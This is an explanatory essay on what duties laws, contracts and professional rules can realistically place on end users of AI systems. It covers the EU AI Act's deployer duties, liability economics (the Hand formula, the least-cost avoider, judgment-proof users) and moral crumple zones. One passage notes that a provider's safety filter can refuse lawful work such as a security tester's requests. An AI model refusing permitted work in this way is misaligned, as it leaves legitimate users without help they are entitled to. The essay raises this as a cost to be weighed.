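# What duties can realistically be placed on end users of capable AI systems

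## Who is an end user, and what kinds of duty can be placed on one?

An end user of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the person who gives the system its task and receives its output, at home or at work. Most rules about AI apply to the companies that build it, but a growing number apply to users. Contracts forbid certain uses, professional bodies expect their members to check AI-written work, and some laws require people to disclose that a picture or text was made by AI. The usual argument for such duties is that the user decides what the system is used for. But users often cannot see how a system works or where it fails, and a duty may then do little more than shift blame, which here means moving legal or moral responsibility to another party without reducing the harm.

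### The chain from provider to end user

A provider is a company that develops an AI system or offers it under its own name, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. Other businesses often stand between the provider and the end user, for example a bank that builds a provider's model into its customer-service chat. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, uses the term "deployer" for a person or body using an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) instead reserves "deployer" for the business in the middle that adapts a model to a particular purpose, and its "user" is roughly the Act's deployer. It also uses the term "recipient" for a person who experiences what the AI does without having had any part in producing it.

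Knowledge is spread unevenly along this chain, and nobody has all of it. According to Reed and colleagues, developers know the limits and common failures of their models but not how people will use them. The businesses between them and users are often smaller and less technically able, yet they fit the model to the setting where harm occurs. Users understand their own purposes best but may know nothing about the failures the developer has already found.

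One person can also hold more than one place in the chain. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, distinguishes Anthropic itself, "operators" who build products on its models, and users. A developer who builds an app and then uses it is both operator and user, because the role depends on the part someone plays in the conversation. OpenAI likewise sorts instructions by whether they come from the company, a developer or a user, and gives each a level of authority.

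Four cases show how the places combine.

A person who drafts a private letter with a chatbot is only an end user. The AI Act exempts people from deployers' duties when their activity is purely personal and non-professional. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret that exemption broadly, to include a student's homework and even deep fakes that a private individual posts on social media, but not an activity that regularly brings in money. The provider's duties remain. If someone puts AI-generated likenesses on a family Christmas card, the provider must still mark the images in machine-readable form, but the sender does not have to label them. Private use is also the most common kind. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations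 and found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of all usage by July 2025.

A lawyer who files a brief as a sole practitioner is both deployer and end user. In a large firm, the firm is the deployer, and the Commission does not treat employees who act under the firm's instructions and control as separate deployers. The duties of professional conduct still attach to the lawyer personally, so one careless filing can breach both the firm's duties as deployer and the lawyer's own professional duties.

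A security tester probes a computer network for weaknesses with the owner's permission. Testers who use a commercial AI service for this work are both end users and deployers, because they use it professionally. Some also build their own tool around a model and put it into service under their own name, which may make them providers as well.

The shopkeeper in the last case has an AI agent that places orders with suppliers. An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, with little or no input between steps. In EU terms the shopkeeper is a deployer, but one with unusually limited control. Reed and colleagues separate "goal autonomy", which stays with the human, from "solution autonomy", which passes to the agent. The shopkeeper wants full shelves, and the agent picks the supplier, the quantity and when to pay. The Commission expects providers to design such agents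 to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. The provider carries that duty, but the effect is that the supplier learns the agent is acting for the shopkeeper.

### Six kinds of duty

The most common duty is to avoid misusing the system. Providers write it into their acceptable-use terms, and criminal law prohibits much of the same conduct. The letter-writer ordinarily has to do nothing to comply. The duty is awkward for the security tester, because the same request to an AI system may be lawful work or a crime, depending on whether the network's owner has agreed.

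That difficulty leads to a duty to prove identity. An identity check, such as a passport scan, establishes who the user is and may also cover their profession or employer. Without one, a provider has only the user's word. Askell and colleagues discuss a user who claims to be a nurse and asks about medication overdoses. The model cannot confirm the claim, so it risks insulting a real nurse by refusing or endangering someone at risk of suicide by answering. They argue that the model should help unless the context makes the claim implausible or calls for more caution. That is a sensible default for a conversation but would be a weak safeguard for more dangerous requests. Some providers therefore offer trusted access, which gives vetted users capabilities withheld from others.

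An output check is the user's own test of whether what the AI produced is correct. For the lawyer, it means looking up and reading every case the brief cites. The main obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence shows it is wrong. Fluent systems may make this worse. According to *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025), the appearance of rational behaviour can make people less vigilant even when they know the system lacks understanding.

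A duty to disclose AI use is owed to the recipient rather than to the provider or the state. Other kinds of care can sometimes replace disclosure. Under the AI Act, for example, a deployer who publishes AI-written text on a matter of public interest does not have to label it if a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

Supervision differs from an output check mainly in its timing. The lawyer can read the finished brief before filing it, but by the time the shopkeeper reads a list of completed orders, the money has been spent. Supervising an agent therefore means watching it work, limiting what it may spend and being able to stop it. Requiring the user to approve each step is a stricter form of the same duty, but Reed and colleagues warn that people asked to approve an AI's suggestions may eventually just rubber-stamp them.

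Finally, a rule may require users to undergo training before they start, or require their employer to train them. Training prevents harm only if it helps people carry out their other duties better, especially checking and supervising.

### Five means of enforcement

| Means | Who applies it | Whom it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Account closure | The provider | Anyone who uses the provider's own service |
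| Professional discipline | A court or licensing body | Members of a regulated profession, such as the lawyer |
| Regulator's fine | A public authority | Mostly businesses; under the AI Act's deployer rules, not the letter-writer |
| Criminal law | Police, prosecutors and courts | Anyone whom the police can identify and bring to court |
| Damages | The victim, through a civil court | Anyone whom the victim can identify and who can pay |

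A provider can close an account quickly and without going to court, but the user loses only that service and may be able to switch easily to a rival's. Professional discipline is a much heavier threat because it can end a career, but it only applies to people who hold a licence. Criminal law carries the heaviest penalties and usually requires the most proof, including proof of what the user intended or knew.

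Damages are the one means whose main purpose is to compensate the victim. How much the user pays depends on how a court divides the fault, and some evidence suggests that users take on blame that people first assign to the machine. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 199 American mock jurors. Each juror read two of four stories of accidental harm, among them a faked kidnapping and a loss of data, and divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company behind the AI system and the system itself. About 36% of the jurors gave the system some of the blame. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. In between 27% and 73% of the responses that had blamed the system, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim. The figure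 depends on how one counts, and the researchers wrote the stories to sit close to legal thresholds, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often this happens in court. It does suggest that blame assigned to a system will not automatically pass to the company behind it.

The rules for dividing damages can make a defendant with a small share of the fault liable for most of the loss. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a $100,000 loss in which the victim is 1% at fault, one defendant 1% and another 98%. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the remaining $99,000 from either defendant, and will naturally choose the one with money. This makes a law firm worth suing even if its share of the fault is small. The letter-writer, however, may be judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay for the harm they cause or too hard to find, in which case the threat of damages has little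 force.

### The scale of the task

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from the more than 900 million reported earlier in the year. The number of distinct people is probably lower. OpenAI's researchers said in 2025 that they counted log-ins and, for visitors who weren't logged in, browser cookies. If the company still counts this way, one person with two accounts or two devices may be counted twice, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026). But the figure covers only one provider. If one in ten thousand of these users broke a rule each week, there would be 120,000 cases a week, far more than any court system or licensing body could hear.

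Only automated monitoring works at this volume, and even an accurate filter would raise many false alarms. By mid-2025, ChatGPT's weekly users, a little over 700 million of them, were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, or 29,000 a second, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. A filter that wrongly flagged one message in 100,000 would have raised 25,000 false alarms a day. Someone would have to review those alarms, or the provider would have to close accounts without review.

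Some users are much easier to find than others. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, about one in twelve weekly users, and a payment can usually be traced to a name. OpenAI also has more than two million business customers, according to CTV News, and a regulator can look most businesses up in a register. Visitors who never log in are harder to find, and they have no account for the provider to close.

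Providers have no control over users who run open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run without the provider's involvement. The provider cannot see these users' messages or demand an identity check, and it has no account to close. They also lose the provider's filters and its indemnity, the promise to cover a customer's legal losses. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a firm that retrains a Llama model for its own purposes is responsible for every stage of the system. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the Act relaxes some of the provider's duties once a model's files are public, because the provider no longer controls the model, and that the burden then shifts to whoever puts the model to use.

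The security tester may have a good reason to choose such a model, since a client's secrets then never leave the tester's own machine. An intruder gets the same privacy. Both can still be fined, prosecuted or sued, but the authorities or the victim must first identify the person who used the model.

### When is a duty realistic?

Whether a duty can do more than assign blame depends on five questions.

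1. Can the user know what the duty requires?
2. Can the user do it at tolerable cost?
3. Would anyone notice a breach?
4. Would the sanction bite?
5. Does harm then fall?

Legal thinking about fault has long considered questions of knowledge and cost. Reed and colleagues draw on earlier work arguing that a party can fairly be held accountable only if it has knowledge and control at the same time. AI users may lack the knowledge because suppliers keep it confidential, because suppliers never realised that they had created a risk, or because the risk arises only when several components are combined in use. Contracts do not fill this gap, since every set of terms examined in *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) makes users liable for outputs without explaining how to control them. Teichmann's criteria for allocating duties are control, foreseeability, capability and benefit. Benefit belongs to a separate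 argument, because profiting from a system may make it fair for someone to pay without making them any better at preventing harm.

Anyone imposing a duty on users has to weigh the effort it requires against what the tool is for. A lawyer who looks up every citation still saves time on the drafting, but a shopkeeper who must approve every order loses most of the benefit of having an agent and will be tempted to approve them without reading.

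Whether a breach is detected depends largely on whether somebody has a motive to look for it. The opposing side in a lawsuit has a motive to search a brief for invented cases. Nobody audits private letters, so a duty to disclose AI use in them would be very easy to obey but nearly impossible to enforce. A sanction also won't deter someone who can easily escape it, however reliably the provider applies it. For example, a skilled intruder whose account is closed can download an open-weight model the same evening.

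Whether a duty reduces harm is the hardest thing to establish, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the duty. Determined offenders may move to another tool, and harm may fall because the models improved rather than because of the duty. Counts of breaches can also make a duty look less effective than it is. If courts sanction more lawyers each year for citing cases that do not exist, the sanctions may be failing, or more lawyers may be using AI. The rate of sanctions per AI-assisted filing would help distinguish these explanations, but calculating it requires knowing how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and got right.

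## When should a duty rest with the user instead of the maker?

A duty on users can reduce harm and still be a poor choice if the provider could have prevented the same harm at lower cost. Lawyers and economists have studied such comparisons since the 1960s, mostly for cars, factories and ships, and many would place responsibility on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Critics reply that people tend to blame the person nearest the machine, who may have had little power to prevent the harm.

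### The least-cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi, a law professor at Yale, developed the idea that the cost of an accident should fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can avoid it most cheaply. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) gives a short version. The goal is to minimise the total cost of accidents and of avoiding them, including losses that it would seem callous to price, such as the loss of a leg. A party that faces the full loss has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and no reason to take any others.

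If the law places a loss on the wrong party, the loss will probably stay there, because chatbot users must accept the provider's terms or go without. If bargaining cost nothing, any starting point would lead to an efficient result. For example, if the law made users pay for harms that providers could prevent more cheaply, users would pay the providers to prevent them. Calabresi and Melamed credit this argument to the economist Ronald Coase, but add that nobody believes bargaining is free in practice.

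Courts and legislators will often be unsure which party can prevent a harm most cheaply (the "least-cost avoider"). Calabresi and Melamed would then place the cost of the harm on whichever party can most cheaply induce the other to act. For consumer AI, that is usually the provider, which can change a price, a warning or a default setting for millions of people at once, while users would first have to find each other and organise.

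A provider can use its contracts to pass on losses without helping anyone prevent them. *Humans Outside the Loop* lists contractual limits on liability among the things that distance the organisations creating AI products from the harm they cause. It proposes moving liability from the "humans in the loop", who work with a system's output, to the people outside the loop.

### The Hand formula

In negligence cases, courts usually decide whether a particular party took reasonable care, which is a narrower question than who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier after men from a tug adjusted its lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a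 hole in the barge's hull. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The barge's attendant had left 21 hours before it broke loose.

Judge Learned Hand wrote that the barge owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is careless if B is less than P times L. Hand counted more than money as a burden. An attendant must be able to go ashore at times, because "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". But the harbour was crowded and wartime work there was hasty, which made an accident more likely. The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

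The owner was also the victim, so its carelessness reduced what it could recover. It received full compensation for the damage from the collision, which an attendant could not have prevented. The owner, the tug's owner and the company that had chartered the tug each bore a third of the damage from the sinking. Similarly, a shopkeeper whose AI agent orders the wrong stock may have a claim against the provider and still bear part of the loss for failing to set a spending limit.

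Calabresi and Hirschoff preferred a test for strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, to the Hand formula. Under their test, a court would decide only which party was better placed to weigh the costs and benefits, rather than weighing them itself, and would leave the loss with that party. This is attractive for AI because a judge will rarely know how often a model fails at a particular task, while the provider may know or could find out by testing.

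### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI system makes an error that causes $20,000 of harm once in every 10,000 uses, so the expected harm is $2.00 a use. The provider can install a filter that costs $0.20 a use and cuts the error rate to one in 50,000. The user can check the output, which costs $5 (six minutes at $50 an hour) and halves whatever error rate remains. The table gives the total cost per use, including both the precautions and the expected harm.

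| Precautions taken | Total if the harm is $20,000 | Total if the harm is $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.00 | $200.00 |
| Filter only | $0.60 | $40.20 |
| Output check only | $6.00 | $105.00 |
| Both | $5.40 | $25.20 |

With $20,000 at stake, the filter prevents $1.60 of expected harm and costs $0.20. Once it is in place, the check prevents only another $0.20 of harm and costs $5, so requiring every user to check would waste almost all of their effort. With $2 million at stake, the filter still prevents more harm per dollar, but the check is also worth its $5 cost because it prevents $20 of harm.

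The check is worth its cost when the harm exceeds $100,000 without a filter, or $500,000 with the filter. Between those figures, whether a user should check depends on what the provider has already done, and a user who doesn't know how well the filter works can't apply the Hand formula correctly.

The example also assumes the check catches half the errors that get past the filter. A real filter might remove the obvious errors and leave the subtle ones, which people often miss. With $2 million at stake, the check has to catch at least one in eight of the remaining errors to be worth $5.

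Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, and others have analysed accidents that both sides can help to prevent, and they usually conclude that a negligence rule can give each side a reason to act. If the provider has to pay only when it has no adequate filter, it will install one. Users then bear any remaining losses they suffer, so they will check when it is worth the effort. If the provider had to pay for every loss, users would have no financial reason to check unless courts reduced compensation for those who skipped a worthwhile precaution. When the victim is a third party, the court can hold the provider and the user each to their own standard of care.

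Under a negligence rule, however, people who take due care do not pay for the harm their activity still causes, so they may do too much of it (Shavell 1986, *The Judgment Proof Problem*). In the example, every high-stakes use still carries $40 of expected harm when the provider has a filter in place. The provider pays none of that, so it has no financial reason to discourage uses worth less than $40.

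### Users who cannot pay

These calculations assume that whoever is liable can pay. Shavell gives the example of a person with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm. That person can lose only $30,000, so they will take only as much care as they would to avoid $30,000 of harm. They may also take part in an activity that they would avoid if they had to bear its full cost.

In the invented example, the effect is large. Suppose $2 million is at stake, the filter is in place and the user owns $30,000. Without a check, the user's expected payment is $0.60 per use. A user who thinks only about money would not spend $5 on a check to avoid that, even though the check would save other people $20.

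In Shavell's model, negligence rules also work better than strict liability for people with limited assets, because a careful person escapes liability altogether instead of merely becoming less likely to face it. In the example, a user would need more than $250,000 in assets for the check to be worthwhile under negligence, and more than $500,000 under strict liability. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, adds that the comparison can change when care costs money instead of effort. The choice of rule makes little difference for most individual users, because their assets fall well short of both figures.

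One remedy is compulsory insurance, which many countries already require of drivers. People with few assets have little reason to buy it voluntarily. In one of Shavell's examples, if someone with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victim. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) considers someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Uninsured, this person faces an expected payment of $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, which is closer to the $10,000 of expected harm and may persuade the person not to take the risk.

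Insurance can make people more careful if the insurer can see how careful they are, because it can then charge careful customers less. Shavell calculates that cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $100 to an uninsured person but saves an insured one $500 in premiums. If the insurer can't see how careful people are, insurance makes them less careful, because they pay the same premium whatever they do and the insurer covers the loss. In the 1986 model, people with compulsory full cover from such an insurer take no care at all.

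Insurers would have serious trouble verifying that users check outputs. Full cover for the $2 million harm would cost $20 a use for someone who checks and $40 for someone who doesn't, so the discount would easily justify a $5 check. But an insurer can see from a log that a lawyer opened a case, and can't easily see whether the lawyer read it. It can much more easily confirm a spending limit on an agent, so insurance would probably do more to encourage such limits than careful reading.

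Compulsory insurance would also exclude people who cannot afford the premium, including some who should be able to use the system because its use is worth more to them than the harm it risks. Shavell therefore finds that the best requirement may be for less than full cover. Requiring users to own a minimum amount of assets is cruder still, since it excludes everyone with less, including people willing to pay for the expected harm.

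The other remedies that Shavell discusses rely on someone besides the injurer. The law can extend liability to a party with more money, such as an employer, which helps to the extent that this party can control the injurer's behavior. A regulator can require precautions directly, if it knows which ones are needed. Criminal penalties can deter people who have nothing to lose financially, but imprisonment is expensive for society.

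### Control and blame

The economic argument also assumes that courts and the public can tell who was in control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, gives reasons to doubt this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

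Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made mistakes, including shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But a valve had jammed open, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the readings the operators relied on were misleading. Managers had also put off repairing a filter they knew was faulty. Newspapers still blamed human error, and a presidential commission said the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

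A person supervising an AI agent is in a position somewhat like that of the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing 228 people. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the failure can officially be attributed only to the pilot, even though research has found that people are bad at taking over suddenly. A provider whose agent asks for approval before each step could similarly argue that its product worked properly and the user approved the mistake.

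In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software failed to recognise the victim as a pedestrian, and running that software disabled the car's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Yet the local police chief initially suspected that Uber was not at fault, and when Elish wrote, the safety driver faced possible charges of vehicular manslaughter.

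Fault can be shared, so an operator need not be either wholly responsible or innocent. The driver had been looking down and may have been watching a video, and a court could blame her for that while also blaming Uber for turning off the automatic braking. Under the Hand formula, leaving the braking on and watching the road would each have been a small burden compared with the risk of a fatal accident.

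A court's ability to divide blame does not fully answer Elish, because someone must first notice the less visible fault. Elish argues that crumple zones are most likely to form just after a well-publicised accident, before investigators finish their work, but they are not inevitable. When the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, investigators had months to examine it before the accidents became public, and the manufacturer got the blame. Elish also writes about public perceptions and leaves legal liability aside. Those perceptions can still affect court cases, as Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with mock jurors suggests, but we can infer little from the Three Mile Island headlines about how a judge would divide damages.

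### Why negligence fits AI users badly

Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, deals with the law directly. Selbst is mainly concerned with tools that advise a person who then decides, such as software that recommends a medical treatment. Courts will not find someone negligent for harm that greater care could not have prevented. Selbst gives four reasons why this makes it hard to hold AI users responsible:

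- Many tools look for patterns that people can't see, so users often can't tell an error from a success.
- Human attention and memory are limited, and working with a machine exposes those limits.
- AI brings new security weaknesses into decisions that previously involved no software.
- Statistical tools may spread their errors unevenly across groups, and a test of individual fault is poorly suited to dealing with that.

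Selbst concludes that victims will regularly go without compensation. A tool may injure fewer patients than an unaided doctor would, but those it injures will struggle to show that anyone was careless. Courts normally adapt as people become familiar with a technology, but company secrecy and rapid change may prevent that with AI. Selbst therefore suggests that the law should at least require AI to be transparent and interpretable, so that people can understand how it reaches its results.

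Some duties should stay with users, who can shift blame to manufacturers just as manufacturers can shift it to them. Selbst wants users to keep a duty of reasonable care and objects that otherwise a professional could escape it "by buying a fancier computer".

The first of the four reasons also applies much less to some common uses of today's chatbots. A doctor may be unable to tell whether a risk score is wrong, but a lawyer can check whether a cited case exists. Lawyers also now know that chatbots invent cases, so they can foresee the error. A duty to catch the error therefore makes much more sense for the lawyer than for the doctor.

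Where the user could not have prevented the harm, the victim may have a claim against the developer. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is the best basis for such claims and proposes making it easier to prove. Under this proposal, if a model behaved much as a person would in committing a crime or an intentional wrong, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer had been careless. But Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing their models' risks. Users need that information to take reasonable care, so Ramakrishnan also calls for regulation before models are released.

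### Changing people or changing systems

A more general objection comes from behavioural science. In *The i-frame and the s-frame*, Chater and Loewenstein (2023) distinguish policies that try to change individual behaviour (the "i-frame") from policies that change the system in which people act (the "s-frame"). Both had long supported the individual approach and now consider that a mistake. They write that its results have been "disappointingly modest". Worse, it can draw attention and support away from changes to the system, and companies that oppose regulation have long encouraged this.

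Similarly, an AI provider that wants to avoid a costly filter would rather discuss responsible use. But the disappointing results come largely from mild measures, such as reminders and changes to default options. A court that can end a lawyer's career applies far more pressure, so we cannot conclude from those results that professional duties will fail too.

The two approaches can also be combined. In the worked example, the best outcome for the $2 million harm requires both the filter and the check. The danger is that legislators or judges will accept the user's duty as a substitute for the provider's. The check alone would cost $105 a use, compared with $40.20 for the filter alone.

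### What only the user knows

Knowing what the output is for gives users one clear advantage over providers. A provider may receive two nearly identical requests to translate a page of instructions, one for a board game and the other for a hospital pump. Each user knows whether a mistake might kill someone or would only spoil a game, but the provider can't easily tell.

That is a good reason to give users a duty that grows with the stakes, but a much weaker reason to require everyone to check everything. The provider still has work to do. It can publish error rates so that users can judge when a check is worthwhile, and it can make checks cheaper, for example by linking each claim to its source. If the check in the example cost $0.50 instead of $5, it would be worthwhile for any harm above $50,000, even with the filter in place.

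A user who deliberately misuses an AI system is the least-cost avoider, because they can prevent the harm by choosing not to cause it, and they deserve the blame. US law largely takes this view of guns, and a federal statute shields gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. But putting the whole duty on the user will not prevent much harm if that user cannot be traced, cannot pay damages or is not deterred. A filter may then be worth having even though the provider has done nothing wrong.

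The filter's cost has to include the lawful work it blocks, such as work by a security tester whose requests look like an intruder's. In the example with $20,000 at stake, the filter would no longer be worthwhile if those refusals cost lawful users an average of more than $1.40 per use.

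## What do AI laws ask of users now, and are those rules followed?

AI laws place most user duties on organisations, and few require anything of a person who uses AI at home. The EU's AI Act gives deployers a long list of duties, but the most demanding will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Duties to disclose AI use have taken effect sooner, but the evidence so far suggests that many people do not disclose it.

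### The EU's duties on deployers

The strictest duties cover only "high-risk" systems. These include systems for hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, and safety components in products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the text of the main duties. A deployer of a high-risk system must:

- take technical and organisational measures to use it according to the provider's instructions;
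- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that the input data are relevant and representative, as far as the deployer controls them;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if using it as instructed may be dangerous;
- report serious incidents immediately, to the provider first;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if the deployer controls them;
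- tell workers before using the system on them, and tell people when it makes or helps to make decisions about them.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

Private letters, legal briefs, security tests and stock orders would not ordinarily count as high-risk uses. Article 26 would apply to the shopkeeper only if they used AI for something like sorting job applications. If the provider's instructions then called for a person to review each rejection, the shopkeeper would have to pick someone who understood the tool and could overrule it.

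Article 26 places these duties on the employer, not on the employee who oversees the system. This partly addresses Elish's concern that operators take the blame for systems they barely control, because an employer who gives an overseer no training or authority is in breach. But a regulator can inspect training records much more easily than it can find out whether the overseer was paying attention, and a firm with excellent records could still have a reviewer who approves everything.

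Monitoring is also harder for a small deployer than the text suggests. A shop that hires five people a year could not tell from its own cases that a tool unfairly rejects older applicants, though a provider with thousands of customers might see the pattern easily. The shop's duty to suspend the system begins only when the shop has reason to think there is a risk, so in practice that duty may depend on a warning from the provider.

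A smaller group of deployers must also assess a high-risk system's effect on people's fundamental rights before first using it. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, this group includes public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who it may affect, what could go wrong, who will oversee it and how people can complain, and then send the results to the regulator.

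### What changed in July 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of this without changing the wording of Article 26. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start.

| Duty on deployers | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Support the AI literacy of staff (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
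| Disclose deepfakes and some published text (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 26 and 27, for listed uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Legislators justified the delay by saying that technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. That is a stronger argument for delaying providers' duties than deployers', because a deployer can keep logs for six months or tell workers about a hiring tool without a European standard. But a deployer cannot follow instructions that the provider has not yet written, so the two sets of duties are hard to separate completely.

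Older systems may be exempt for much longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the rules for listed uses will cover a system already on the market in December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. The European Parliament and Council add that further units of the same type and model are also exempt, as long as the design does not change significantly. An employer could therefore start using a hiring tool in 2028 without any duties under Article 26 if the provider sold the first copy in 2027. Frequent updates to AI products may limit the exemption in practice, but a deployer will not always know whether an update was significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

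The new regulation also simplified the fundamental rights assessment but did not remove it. Deployers may now refer to the relevant parts of a data protection assessment instead of repeating them, and the EU's AI Office must give them a template.

The change to Article 4 goes further. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, which roughly means the skills and knowledge people need to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who use AI on their behalf, but they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". They should take account of those people's knowledge and experience, the setting, and the people the system will affect.

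The first sentence of the article still binds deployers. The law firm Cooley describes the duty as shifting towards the Commission and the member states, which must now support companies' efforts, but it agrees that the underlying obligation remains, though companies have less to prove.

Unlike Article 26, Article 4 applies whatever the risk of the system. A law firm has to do something to help its staff understand a chatbot, and so does a shopkeeper with one employee. A short course would probably be enough, even if the employee learned little from it. The legislators accepted this because companies, especially small ones, had complained about the burden. Almost any employer can therefore meet the duty, but meeting it is weak evidence that employees use AI safely.

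### Disclosing deepfakes and AI-written text

The disclosure duties for deployers in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, deployers of generative AI must disclose that a deepfake is artificial, and that text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest was written by AI. Deployers of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits must tell the people exposed to them that the systems are in use.

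Under the Act, a deepfake is an image, sound recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that whether something would falsely appear authentic depends partly on its audience. Viewers of a feature film do not expect its computer-generated backgrounds to be real, so the producer usually has nothing to label. For an evidently artistic or satirical work, a deployer can give the disclosure in a way that does not spoil it.

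A label must be visible or audible by the time someone first sees or hears the content. Providers must also add a machine-readable mark to their systems' output, but a deployer cannot rely on that mark, because an ordinary viewer would need software to find it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and authorities can consider a company's size.

According to the European Commission, the exception for text under human review or editorial control applies only if a reviewer with relevant knowledge examines the substance, so a spell-check is not enough. The exception gives publishers a reason to read what they publish, which may protect readers better than a label would. But it also makes a breach difficult to prove, because a regulator that suspects an unlabelled article came straight from a chatbot must find out how the publisher reviewed it, if at all.

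Responsibility can also be lost when work passes from one business to another. The European Commission says that if a company commissions an advertisement but makes no decisions about the agency's use of AI, the agency, not the company, is the deployer and must arrange for viewers to see the label. Platforms that only host the advertisement are not deployers either, although the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve labels and marks.

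### What is left for a private person

The Act requires very little of users because it exempts purely personal use, including deepfakes that people post on social media. Other laws still apply, such as those on defamation, fraud and data protection.

Whether use counts as personal or professional depends more on money and work than on audience size. A video maker with a small but steady advertising income must label a deepfake, while a hobbyist whose video reaches five million people need not. If someone makes the same video on behalf of a political party, the party rather than the maker is the deployer and must label it.

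There are good reasons for the exemption, since a regulator could not supervise hundreds of millions of people and requiring labels on family jokes would be absurd. But an unpaid stranger can deceive a viewer as easily as an advertising agency can. The European Commission's guidelines on the exemption are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could set different limits on it.

### How other countries treat users

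| Law | Duty on a business that uses AI | Duty on a private person |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Notices, explanations and human review for important decisions | None |
| China's labelling measures | Declare AI content when posting it | The same |
| India's 2026 rules | Declare realistic AI content on large platforms | The same |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Notify users and label output, if it offers AI products or services | None |
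| Japan's AI act | Cooperate with government measures | Try to learn about AI and to cooperate |

Colorado's legislature replaced its 2024 AI law with a narrower one before the original took effect. The 2024 law would have required reasonable care from developers and deployers of high-risk systems, as well as annual impact assessments. The new law drops both requirements but keeps duties of transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026 and that it applies when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision about a consumer.

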